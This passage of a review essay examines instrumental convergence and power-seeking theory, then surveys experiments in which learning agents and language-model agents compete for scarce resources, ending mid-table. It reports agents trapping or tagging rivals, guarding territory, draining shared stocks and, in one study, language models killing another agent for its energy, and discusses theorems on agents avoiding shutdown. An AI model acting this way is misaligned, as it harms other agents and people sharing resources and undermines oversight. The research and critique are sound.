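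The corridor result is better evidence because the agents cannot overlap, which makes space a shared resource. But A's reward also depended on H's position. This probably explains part of the benefit of trapping H, because A could then keep the two of them in a joint position that suited it. If A's reward had depended only on its own cell, A would have gained little from trapping H beyond a clear path.

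Harris describes the findings as "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis", at least in the settings they examined. That seems too strong, given how the rewards worked. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) makes a similar but more general criticism, that such studies may set up conditions in which convergence appears as zero-sum competition. Harris and Suo are cautious about the scope of their work, calling their conclusions "grounded in anecdotal examples". They report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran.

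A fairer test would reward each agent for its own position or holdings, and add something that one agent can take before the other does. The experimenters could then vary the supply, as Leibo and colleagues did with apples, and see when the POWER correlation turns negative. Both agents should keep learning, and the training should be repeated many times in case there are several equilibria. For each run, the experimenters should compare what H gets with the best it could get against A's final policy, to distinguish a lost option from an outdated policy. They should also choose the mazes and reward distributions in advance. Harris and Suo suggest trying sparser rewards, since uniform random numbers are unlike most real goals.

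### Games in which one agent's gain is always another's loss

Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, looked at games where conflict is certain from the start. In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. Each player has a goal drawn at random, and everyone's strategy is fixed. A player's power is its attainable return, as defined earlier, averaged over the goals it might have. The theorem is

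power₁ + power₂ + … + powerₙ ≥ c

with equality exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. Each player's power is at least what the player actually gets, and what they actually get adds up to c. A player's power exceeds what it gets only if it isn't playing a best response.

In Matching Pennies, for example, the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0, so c = 1. If both players always show heads, the player who wants a match always wins and has a power of 1. The other player could win every time by switching to tails, so it also has a power of 1, and the total is 2. If both choose at random with equal probability, neither can win more than half the time, so each has a power of 1/2 and the total falls to 1.

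Stavrianos calls this power-scarcity. As players improve, they stop making mistakes that others can exploit, and power becomes harder to gain except at someone's expense. But the theorem assumes that the players' rewards have a constant sum, so it can't show that agents with unrelated goals will conflict. Two such agents can often both succeed or both fail, and then their rewards don't have a constant sum.

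At the other extreme, where all players have identical rewards, Stavrianos only suspects that each has as much power as in its best case. This can't be true at every equilibrium. Suppose two agents get 2 each if both choose route X, 1 each if both choose route Y, and nothing if they choose different routes. Both choosing Y is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone gets nothing. Each agent can then get at most 1, although its best case is 2.

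### Agents can want different kinds of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what we can predict about an agent if we know only that it maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If a choice widens this range in every direction, an agent with random goals is practically certain to take it, and will accept some small risk to get it. More money or energy could widen the range in this way if it improves the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is.

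Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, though. For these, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can reliably predict what an agent with random goals will prefer. Here is his construction with four outcomes. The shield option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost option lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. The expected utilities are:

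| Agent | Shield | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome worth 0, the rest 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, the rest 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easily satisfied might want a battery as insurance against blackouts, while one that is hard to satisfy might want all the computing time it can get for an ambitious project. The two could share a building without much trouble, which weakens the argument's first premise, that agents with unrelated goals want the same means.

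People who manage a shared resource usually know something about its users' goals, and this knowledge can settle many of the comparisons that Tarsney's proof leaves open. Amounts of a single resource are also easier to rank than different kinds of power. A car with 10 kilowatt-hours in its battery can make any trip it could make with 5, and some others. Tarsney accepts a version of this point for all-purpose resources, though he adds that it involves quite a bit of idealisation. His objection is therefore stronger when agents choose among different means than when they divide one supply.

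Even if everybody wants more power, one agent's gain need not be another's loss. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who would all accept any topping that one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the order, in his sense, without taking any from the others. He thinks that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer, because one agent can then get its way only if the others can't prevent it. He leaves the exact conditions open. When agents use up a resource, the conflict doesn't depend on whether they are willing to defer, because two electric cars can't use the same kilowatt-hour.

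Tarsney also expects convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and has drawbacks. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that power-seeking systems would compete with each other and with humans, and that their success would depend on the opposition they face.

### Useful things that agents don't pursue

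Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that something would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Each claim can be true without the next. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

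Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Competition over a shared resource requires much less than that. A reservation system can take the last table without pursuing any wider goal. The bank example also involves a person who cares about the people he would rob, so his goals and theirs aren't unrelated. A program rewarded only for its own confirmed seats has no comparable restraint. But Thorstad is right that usefulness alone doesn't determine what an agent will do, and if the program's reward also gives even modest weight to other diners, the prediction may change.

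Thorstad also has three objections to using the theorem on POWER as evidence of a threat. The theorem shows that agents tend to keep their options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the further step, that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents". Thorstad reports a counterargument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering others may remove options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. For instance, a van company that ruins its only rival can no longer swap parcels with it. When a fixed supply gets used up, a larger share for one agent does mean less for the rest, but this follows from arithmetic, without the theorem or the conjecture.

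Thorstad's next objection is about counting. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one state, or enter a room with two states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of eight connected states, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If every relabelling of the rewards counts equally, the highest reward lies in Dreamland 80% of the time, so a far-sighted agent would usually go there. He concludes that either the threat is easy to remove or the counting argument is unsound. The best reply is to count only differences that matter to the agent's goals. Another kilowatt-hour would then count because it makes new trips possible, but another way of counting sheep probably wouldn't. The reply is reasonable, but it requires knowing something about the goals, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

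Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on relabelled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would behave terribly, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become that person. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) addresses a narrower worry by extending the theorem from optimal agents to any whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. It still concerns most possible settings of an agent's parameters, which may differ from those that training produces. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the prediction to learned policies only to the extent that they optimise the reward function they were trained on. Turner went further in a 2023 note on *The More Power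 At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, calling that related result "practically irrelevant to alignment" because reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal.

Thorstad's objection therefore seems sound against predictions about agents whose goals nobody knows. It matters less in the garage, where we know that both cars need charge and can add up how much they need.

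### Agents that want only a limited amount

The argument fails when each agent wants only a limited amount and there is enough for all of them, as in the earlier example of two agents that each needed 4 units. But an agent may still want unlimited resources to achieve a limited goal.

Suppose each unit is a battery cell that fails with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, and the agent needs at least 4 working cells. Its chance of success depends on how many it takes:

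| Cells taken | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 4 working | 66% | 92% | 98% | 99.7% |

Every extra cell raises an agent's chance of success a little. If taking cells carries no penalty, an agent that maximises this chance will keep taking them, and two such agents will conflict over any finite supply. Even a small penalty changes this. If each cell carries a penalty equivalent to 2 percentage points of success, a sixth cell is still worth taking because it adds 6.6 points, but a seventh is not because it adds only 1.3.

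An agent that accepts any good enough result may also take more than it needs, because it is indifferent between taking the extra and leaving it. Suppose the cells are now perfectly reliable, and the agent accepts any plan that gets it at least 4. If it has ten plans, one for each number of cells from 1 to 10, seven are acceptable. If it picks one of these seven at random, it takes 7 cells on average, and it takes more than it needs six times out of seven.

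Limited wants prevent conflict only if something also makes the agent stop taking more, such as a penalty for each unit or a rule to take the smallest amount that is good enough. Even then, the supply has to cover the agents' safety margins. Two agents that would need 8 reliable cells between them need 12 if the cells are unreliable and each agent insists on a 95% chance of success. If there are only 10 and one agent takes its 6 first, the other is left with 4 and a 66% chance.

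## How scarcity changes what independent learners do

When a supply is too small for everyone, agents can race each other for it, drive each other away, trade, or leave some for the rest. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues began a line of experiments on which of these options independent learners discover.

### When a long game is a social dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is a single action. In a simulated world that runs for a thousand steps, one step forward is neither cooperative nor uncooperative, so Leibo and colleagues apply these words to whole policies. They pick a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one as defecting, and the rest as neither.

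They then reduce the long game to a small one:

1. Collect some cooperative policies and some defecting ones.
2. Draw a policy for each player and let the two play an episode.
3. Repeat this for every pairing until the average returns settle.
4. Treat the averages as the payoffs R, P, S and T, and apply the usual test for a social dilemma.

If the averages pass, the game is a sequential social dilemma, and the table of averages is its empirical payoff matrix. Suppose two peaceful agents collect 60 apples each (R) and two aggressive agents collect 30 each (P). When an aggressive agent meets a peaceful one, the aggressive agent collects 80 (T) and the peaceful one collects 10 (S). The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, because it has both greed (80 > 60) and fear (30 > 10). With more apples, the same policies might give R = 100, P = 70, S = 80 and T = 95, and the game would no longer be a dilemma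 because neither motive remains.

The matrix depends on which policies go into it. In the first of their two games, Leibo and colleagues took the peaceful policies from agents trained with plentiful apples. These agents had no chance to adapt to an aggressive rival before the test. An agent that had learned to dodge would probably lose less, which would raise S and weaken the motive of fear.

### Gathering

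In this game, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and reappears after a set time. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Removing a rival earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often in worlds where apples took longer to reappear and in worlds where a tagged rival stayed away longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

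A simplified example shows why both conditions matter. Say each agent can pick up at most one apple per step, and the two split the supply equally. Tagging takes two steps, in which the attacker collects nothing. It then has the whole supply to itself until the rival returns. If two apples appear per step, each agent already collects all it can, so removing the rival gains nothing. With a smaller supply, tagging a peaceful rival pays only if the extra apples outweigh the two lost steps. It does so when the supply is below these levels, in apples per step:

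| Discount factor γ | Rival gone for 5 steps | Rival gone for 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never pays | never pays |
| 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.60 |
| 0.99 | 1.41 | 1.83 |

Leibo and colleagues treat the removal time as a measure of the harm conflict causes. But a longer removal also increases the attacker's gain, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

Most of the dilemmas found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both greed and fear favor aggression. Greed is the temptation to remove the rival and take all the apples. Fear is the fear of getting none, because a peaceful agent never gets any apples when facing an aggressive one, while two aggressive agents keep removing each other and so each get some time alone with the apples.

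Peaceful gathering counts as cooperation in their analysis but not under the definition used here. An agent that ignored its rival would also just collect apples, so peaceful agents only reach their disregard returns. Tagging is interference because it lowers the return its rival can get.

### Wolfpack

In the second game, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, called the capture radius, gets a reward. The reward per wolf is higher if both are within that radius, which reflects the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Hunting together is cooperation in the stricter sense because it earns the wolves more than ignoring each other would.

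The wolves captured prey together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the capture radius was wider. Sometimes they met first and hunted as a pair, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for the other. The empirical payoff matrix could be a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt, depending on the bonus and the radius. Since Leibo and colleagues varied how much the wolves gained from hunting together and not the supply of prey, Wolfpack is evidence about incentives to cooperate rather than about scarcity.

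### Changing the learner instead of the world

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues kept the games the same and changed the agents' discount factor, the amount of past experience they stored for training, and the size of their neural networks:

| Change | Beam use in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more | more |
| More stored experience | less | less |
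| Larger network | more | less |

Network size had opposite effects in the two games because they differ in which behaviour is hard to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, a wolf can chase prey alone, but to hunt jointly it has to coordinate with its partner. In both games, the larger network helped agents learn the behaviour that depends on the other agent, which is harmful in Gathering and helpful in Wolfpack. This explanation fits the results well, though it came after them. A good test would be a version of Gathering in which the beam aims automatically. If the explanation is right, agents with small networks should then become about as aggressive as those with large ones.

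Storing a million past steps instead of 100,000 gave agents more experience of each other. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this helped gatherers dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it, and gave wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

The effect of the discount factor is more surprising, because in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma a high γ makes cooperation possible. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which reinforcement learners settle on cooperation, and also finds that valuing the future over short-term temptation helps them do so. These results don't conflict, because the rewards come at different times. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains from defecting immediately and suffers retaliation later. In Gathering, tagging takes time now and brings its benefit later, so a patient agent has more reason to do it. The gatherers'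 policies also depended only on what they currently saw, which made it hard to punish a rival for its earlier actions.

This reasoning doesn't explain Wolfpack, where Leibo and colleagues found that patience made wolves less likely to wait for each other. If a joint capture gives each wolf a larger reward but takes longer, patience should make them more likely to wait, just as it made the charging program wait for cheaper electricity. Leibo and colleagues explain the effect only for Gathering. Perhaps a high γ made the returns harder to estimate, but the experiment doesn't test this.

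### Exchange around a campfire

Shortage can also give agents a reason to trade. Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained four agents with separate networks in a world with two foods, fruits on the left side of the map and greens on the right. At each step, an agent eats 0.1 units of each food it carries and receives a reward of 1 if it has both foods, but only 0.1 if it has one. The world supplies 20 units of food a day, but four agents eating both foods at every step would need 38.4.

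At night, agents lose up to 10 points per step outside the small area lit by a central campfire. An agent has time to harvest one patch in a day, but not to collect both foods. Agents can put food down and pick it up, but the program has no rule for trading.

For about 55,000 training iterations, the agents mostly foraged by day and waited through the night with one kind of food, but then they learned to trade. In four of five trials they formed two pairs, and over three nights the four agents exchanged about nine fruits and nine greens. Each partner put down half a unit, then they swapped places and picked up what the other had left.

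Changing places is more complicated than meeting on one square, but it gives an agent time to take its food back. To test this, Garbus and Pollack took control of one partner and tried to cheat the other, but never succeeded. A third agent, however, could steal food from seven of the eight pairs. They estimate that an agent loses only about 0.5 points when it is cheated once and gains about 4.5 from a completed exchange.

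In the fifth trial, one agent collected both foods by itself, and two others, which Garbus and Pollack call Blue and Orange, shared a fruit patch. The remaining agent, Pink, had greens to trade and regularly dropped some for Orange before trading with Blue. When the experimenters stopped Pink from doing this, Orange got in the way of the trade and tried to grab the food. Biologists call this behaviour tolerated theft, in which an animal gives up food because it would lose more by defending it. Tolerated theft appeared in 4 of 15 trials, counting two further sets with six units of one food per patch and four of the other.

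Garbus and Pollack varied the penalty for being in the dark but not the total amount of food, so the study can't show that a smaller supply leads to more trade. When the maximum penalty was 3 points per step instead of 10, agents stayed out to collect both foods themselves, traded less and earned less overall. With no penalty, they sometimes dropped food they didn't need but rarely got anything back. Trade therefore required a large penalty for getting the second food alone and long periods near the same partners. Garbus and Pollack cite a 2022 finding by Johanson and colleagues that agents able to drop and pick up food in an environment called Fruit Market learned not to give it away.

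### Rivalry and teamwork in soccer

In soccer, the scarce resource is the ball, which only one player can control at a time. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), Liu, Lever and colleagues trained 32 independent learners to play two against two in a physics simulation. They drew four players at random for each match, so an agent couldn't rely on a fixed teammate. Agents got rewards for goals and, to help them start, small individual rewards for moving towards the ball and moving it towards the opponents' goal. Occasionally, weaker agents copied the networks and settings of stronger ones, with small random changes to the settings.

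At first the players all chased the ball. Later they spread out, and passes over more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over that distance. Liu and colleagues also set up a test in which a player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate waited on one side or the other. They counted passes and interceptions in the first 100 steps of 100 episodes for each position of the teammate:

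| Training steps | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0 and 31 | 100 and 90 |
| 80 billion | 76 and 56 | 24 and 27 |

The discount factor for goals rose as the population evolved, while the one for running towards the ball fell. Unlike in Wolfpack, greater patience accompanied more teamwork. But because teammates win and lose together, passing involves no dilemma between them. The study also has no version without opponents, so it is unclear how much of the teamwork came from rivalry and how much from the shared goal, the long training or the changing rewards. A good pass helps one team by making it harder for the other to get the ball, so teammates cooperate to interfere with their opponents.

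### Newer experiments

Nobody seems to have published a direct rerun of the 2017 experiments in 2025 or 2026, but newer studies support some of the findings and complicate others. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments, extends the empirical payoff test to larger groups. It trains cooperators on a common reward and defectors on their own rewards, then compares what each type earns as the number of cooperators changes. In most of its environments, the results fit the pattern of fear, in which agents do better by cooperating if everyone else cooperates, but better by defecting if some of the others defect.

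Learner settings also matter. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links a loss of cooperation to exploration, the random actions by which learners find out what works. Its agents are placed on a grid, and each plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours. They share one policy, so the result may not carry over to independent learners.

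Scarcity can make agents avoid each other instead of fighting. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) simulates predators and prey that evolve how rewarding they find each other's company. When food regrew more slowly, more of the prey evolved to dislike being near other prey, probably because foraging alone is easier. The comparison is somewhat unreliable because the researchers had to leave out runs due to extinctions, including 8 of 13 in the richest setting.

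Scarcity has more mixed effects on language-model agents. These agents are usually not learners in the sense used so far, because their networks stay fixed during the experiment. In *The Energy Society* (2026), they spend energy on choosing and doing jobs, and earn energy for completing them. Cutting the number of jobs per round from 12 to 6 shortened the time that the larger models stayed active, but three small models stayed active throughout. Two agents became more efficient in the cooperative setting, earning about 1.27 units of energy for each unit they spent, possibly because a shorter list of jobs takes less energy to consider.

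Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put two agents next to each other in a world without food. Each had 20 units of energy and lost at least one per step unless it obtained more. It could share energy, or kill the other agent and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and both Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. How agents responded to severe scarcity therefore depended on the model.

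When the instructions described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in one trial instead of five, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. The framing may well matter, but this experiment is too small to establish that it does.

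Whether adaptation helps or hurts can also depend on the supply. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models decide in each round whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The models forecast demand, and in some versions each agent also adjusted how far it followed its model's forecast. Diverse agents that adapted rarely overloaded the resource when it could serve well over half of them, but when it could serve less than about half, they overloaded it more often than simple agents that decided at random. However, Johnson set the simple agents' probability of trying to use the resource to its capacity divided by the number of agents. Their behaviour therefore already reflected the capacity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sophistication.

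Johnson also reports that when the resource could serve only one agent, in the version where agents formed groups, those that tended to follow their forecasts won 84.2% of the time, even though the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. But an agent also wins by staying away from an overloaded resource. Only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so these agents must have won at least three-quarters of all rounds by staying away rather than by using the resource.

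### Agents can only learn what the environment allows

In a version of Gathering without the beam, an experimenter who measured only beam use would find no aggression however many apples there were, but the agents would still interfere with each other. If one apple appeared per step, an agent alone could collect all of them, while two equally good agents would get half each. Any study of scarcity should therefore count hostile acts and also measure how much each agent's attainable return falls when others share the supply.

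*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated a gathering game for large populations in which agents could kill each other. The trained agents rushed to the food first and attacked when they came close to each other. This resembles the result of Leibo and colleagues, but the demonstration didn't vary the food supply. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, turned off collisions between soccer players, so their agents could not learn to foul.

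Removing attacks doesn't necessarily remove conflict. Orange had no weapon and no special action for stealing, but it could stand in the way and pick up food that others had put down, and it learned to obstruct them using the same few actions that made trade possible.

The ability to attack doesn't make conflict inevitable either. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) used a version of Gathering with four agents and a tagging beam, but a language model wrote one program to control all four, and the program was judged by their total reward. After another AI agent redesigned the procedure for writing the program, total reward reached about 2.5 per step, divided almost equally among the four. The agents could still tag each other, but tagging wastes time and lowers the total. Gallego points out that the agents all serve one objective, so this is no longer a dilemma between self-interested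 agents. The result therefore doesn't contradict the 2017 finding, which concerned agents that each learned from their own reward.

How agents respond to scarcity also depends on what they can perceive. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) describes a simulated beach where agents need water but can find more food inland. Agents with a compass consistently developed the habit of traveling between the two. Those without one had trouble finding their way back to the water, so much of the inland food was out of their reach.

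## Shared stocks that regrow, and when agents use them up

In Gathering, an apple came back after a set time, so the agents could fight over the supply but never use it up for good. A stock such as the fish in a lake grows back only from what is left, so agents can use it up for good if they take too much.

The usual model of such a stock is logistic growth. Let S be the stock left after a harvest, K the most that the lake can hold and r the growth rate. Before the next harvest the stock gains

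rS(1 − S/K)

The gain is small when few fish are left to breed and when the lake is nearly full. It peaks when the stock is at half of capacity, where it equals rK/4. With a capacity K of 100 and a growth rate r of 0.4, the peak is 10 units per round, at a stock of 50.

Suppose four agents start at a stock of 50 and take 3 units each per round. In the first round they take 12 and only 10 grow back, so 48 remain. The next round adds 9.98, which leaves 46.0, and the decline continues:

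| Rounds of harvesting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock left | 50 | 48 | 46.0 | 43.9 | 37.1 | 28.0 | 13.7 | 6.4 |

The agents take 12 units from the lake in each of the first 13 rounds. The stock falls by 2 in the first round and by 7.3 in the thirteenth, because a smaller stock regrows less. In round 14 the lake holds only 8.8 units, and the agents take them all, so nothing ever grows back.

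If the agents take 2 each, a stock between 27.6 and 72.4 grows until it settles at 72.4. They could therefore still save the lake by cutting back to 2 each after nine rounds, when 28.0 units remain, but not after ten, when 24.1 remain. Taking exactly 10 in total is risky because the stock stays at 50 only if nothing disturbs it. If a single unit is lost, regrowth falls slightly below 10 and the stock slowly runs down.

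A fish left in the lake is worth less to an agent that shares the lake with others. At a stock of 30, one extra unit left behind becomes 1.16 units by the next round. A sole owner with a discount factor γ of 0.95 values those 1.16 units at 1.10, so it leaves the unit. If four agents share the lake and each expects to get a quarter of the 1.16 units, each values its share at 0.28, so it takes the unit now.

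A sole owner can also ruin a stock if it is impatient enough. If every fish is worth the same to it, an owner with γ = 0.95 keeps the stock near 43 rather than 50. An owner with γ below 0.71 fishes the lake empty, because the stock never grows by more than 40% per round.

### The fish war

In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) study two rivals who both foresee how their catch affects the stock. In the standard version of their game, the stock y left after fishing grows to yᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1. An unfished lake has a stock of 1. An agent that catches c gets utility ln c, so an extra fish is worth more to an agent that has caught fewer.

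The solution depends on the product p = aγ. A sole owner leaves a fraction p of the stock in each round, while two rivals together leave p/(2 − p). If p is 0.5, the owner leaves 1/2 and the rivals leave 1/3, because at this value each agent does best when its own catch equals what stays in the lake. A sole owner divides the stock into two equal parts, one for itself and one for the lake. Two rivals divide it into three equal parts, and four divide it into five.

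Taking γ = 0.9 and a = 5/9, which gives p = 0.5, the long-run results as fractions of the unfished stock are:

| Agents | Share left each round | Stock before each harvest | Total catch per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.42 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.13 | 0.107 |

Four rivals catch about half as much in total as a sole owner would. Each would do better if all four followed the owner's plan and divided the catch.

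However, the rivals never empty the lake. Akao and Sorger (2012) note that the stock settles at a positive level, below the one that cooperation would give. This is partly because the model assumes logarithmic utility, which makes a catch of zero infinitely bad, and extremely fast growth when the stock is very small. The logistic lake model assumes neither.

*The Tragedy of the Commons?* (Dutta and Sundaram, 1993) shows that rivals in games of this kind can also leave too many fish in equilibrium, although their payoffs always fall short of the best possible. This could happen through a threat tied to the stock. Suppose everyone fishes lightly while the stock is above 60 and grabs all they can once it is lower. Nobody then wants to push it below 60, even if all would prefer a stock of 50. The threat is credible because holding back saves no fish when everyone else is about to grab them.

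In *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, Sorger (1998) finds that a related model has infinitely many equilibria if the resource is productive enough. In some of them, the stock stays near its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. With enough agents, taking everything as fast as possible is also an equilibrium. Patience and a productive resource can therefore make conservation possible, but they don't guarantee it.

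In Levhari and Mirman's original game, each agent responds only to the current stock. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, lets agents respond to history as well, which makes retaliation possible. Suppose two agents with p = 0.5 agree to take a quarter of the stock each, and to go back to taking a third each forever if either cheats. A cheater does best by taking 3/8. It gains 0.118 units of utility once, after subtracting the harm to its own later catches, and then loses 0.118 in each later round of rivalry. The agreement therefore holds if γ is at least 1/2, and at γ = 0.9 the punishment is nine times as large as the gain.

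### Hardin and Ostrom

Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" made the pessimistic view of shared resources famous. Elinor Ostrom responded in *Governing the Commons* (1990) with examples of communities that had kept fisheries, pastures or irrigation systems going. As Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) summarise her explanation in *Draining the Energy Commons*, the users monitored each other, punished violations with escalating penalties and made rules at several levels.

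The two accounts are largely compatible because they describe different games. In Hardin's commons, users decide only how much to take and nobody regulates them, while Ostrom's users can also monitor each other, punish overuse and change the rules. Whether learning agents use up a shared stock therefore depends heavily on which actions the designer gives them besides harvesting.

### Learners that ruin a stock and then fight over it

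*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) gave independent learners one such action. Twelve agents collected apples on a grid, and an apple regrew faster the more apples there were nearby. Once the agents had picked every apple in an area, nothing grew there for the rest of the episode, which lasted about 1,000 steps. As in Gathering, an agent could also fire a beam, which here removed a rival for 25 steps.

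An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. For groups, Perolat and colleagues used four measures, because individual returns said little about the state of the whole:

- Efficiency is the total number of apples collected per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If one of twelve agents gets every apple, equality is 1/12.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, and a steady harvest that ends at step 200 scores about 100.
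- Peace is the average number of agents that are in play and not timed out.

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents moved almost at random, so apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak. The agents also stopped using the beam, which gained them nothing while there were enough apples for everyone.

Then every agent became good at harvesting. They ate the last apple by the middle of an episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random, which left every agent worse off.

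Recovery began after about 1,500 episodes, when the agents learned that tagging a rival left more of the scarce apples for themselves. They gradually began tagging rivals when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined, but efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels because fewer agents were harvesting at once.

The lake with four agents shows why this works. If fighting always keeps one agent away, the other three take 9 units per round, which is less than the peak regrowth of 10, so the stock rises from 50 to about 66. If the agents take turns being away, each averages 2.25 units per round indefinitely. Without the fighting, each gets 3 units per round for thirteen rounds, a little in the fourteenth and nothing after that.

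The definitions of interference and cooperation don't fit this case neatly. Each tag is interference, as in Gathering, yet the agents together collect more than they did when each picked apples as fast as it could. Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam, and those agents learned much less sustainable policies, so they didn't learn restraint as a substitute for tagging each other.

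### Exclusion and unequal shares

When only one of the twelve agents had the beam, it learned to guard a territory. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, kept the apple stock there healthy and collected more apples than they did, while they stripped most of the remaining map. It had its territory almost to itself, so it was likely to benefit later from any apple it left unpicked.

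In another experiment, all the agents had the beam but the maps differed. Where walls made a region easy to defend, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. On a map with one especially rich region, the others never caught up. On maps that were hard to defend, learning first gave no such advantage, and shares were more equal.

Perolat and colleagues also compared the average returns of policies that tagged others with the beam and policies that didn't, in different mixes. Late in training, tagging earned an agent a higher return whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. But the group's total return was highest when seven agents did not tag. The learners had therefore avoided the worst outcome but not reached the best one, and the agents who found a territory first got much of the benefit.

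### Four language models and one energy reserve

The agents of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues are language models in the role of "prosumers", households that both produce and use electricity. The shared resource is electrical energy. The agents have no beam, no walls and no way to communicate.

Each of four households has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day and needs 10 kWh at night, of which 3 kWh is flexible. In every round it decides:

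1. how much of its surplus to store in its own battery and how much to put into the shared reserve;
2. how much flexible demand to switch off at night;
3. how much energy to request from the reserve, once its own battery is empty.

If the households request more energy than the reserve holds, each gets the same fraction of its request, and expensive grid energy covers the rest. A household that stores its whole surplus is short by 2.75 kWh a night, so the four together need 11 kWh.

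The reserve holds 60 kWh, starts at 30 kWh and regrows logistically. Very low levels and heavy use slightly reduce its capacity. The researchers kept demand at 11 kWh and varied the growth rate, giving peak regrowth of 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh and ratios of demand to peak regrowth of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. In another condition, the reserve regrew quickly but demand rose to 16.2 kWh, which again made the ratio 1.2.

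Each agent's goal, as set in the prompt, was to keep its own electricity service going for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate. The agents could see the reserve's current level and the expected inflow, but not earlier rounds, each other's choices or the length of the run, which was 24 rounds. Four copies of the same model played together in each run, and each model played ten runs per condition.

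The main measure is the reserve gap, the average fraction by which the reserve fell short of half its capacity, the level at which it regrows fastest. A gap of 0 means that it never fell short, and a gap of 1 that it was always empty. At a ratio of 0.8, every group had a gap of 0. At 1.0, Gemini's groups averaged 0.005 and the others 0. Above 1.0 the picture changed:

| | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.2, fast regrowth |
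|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 |
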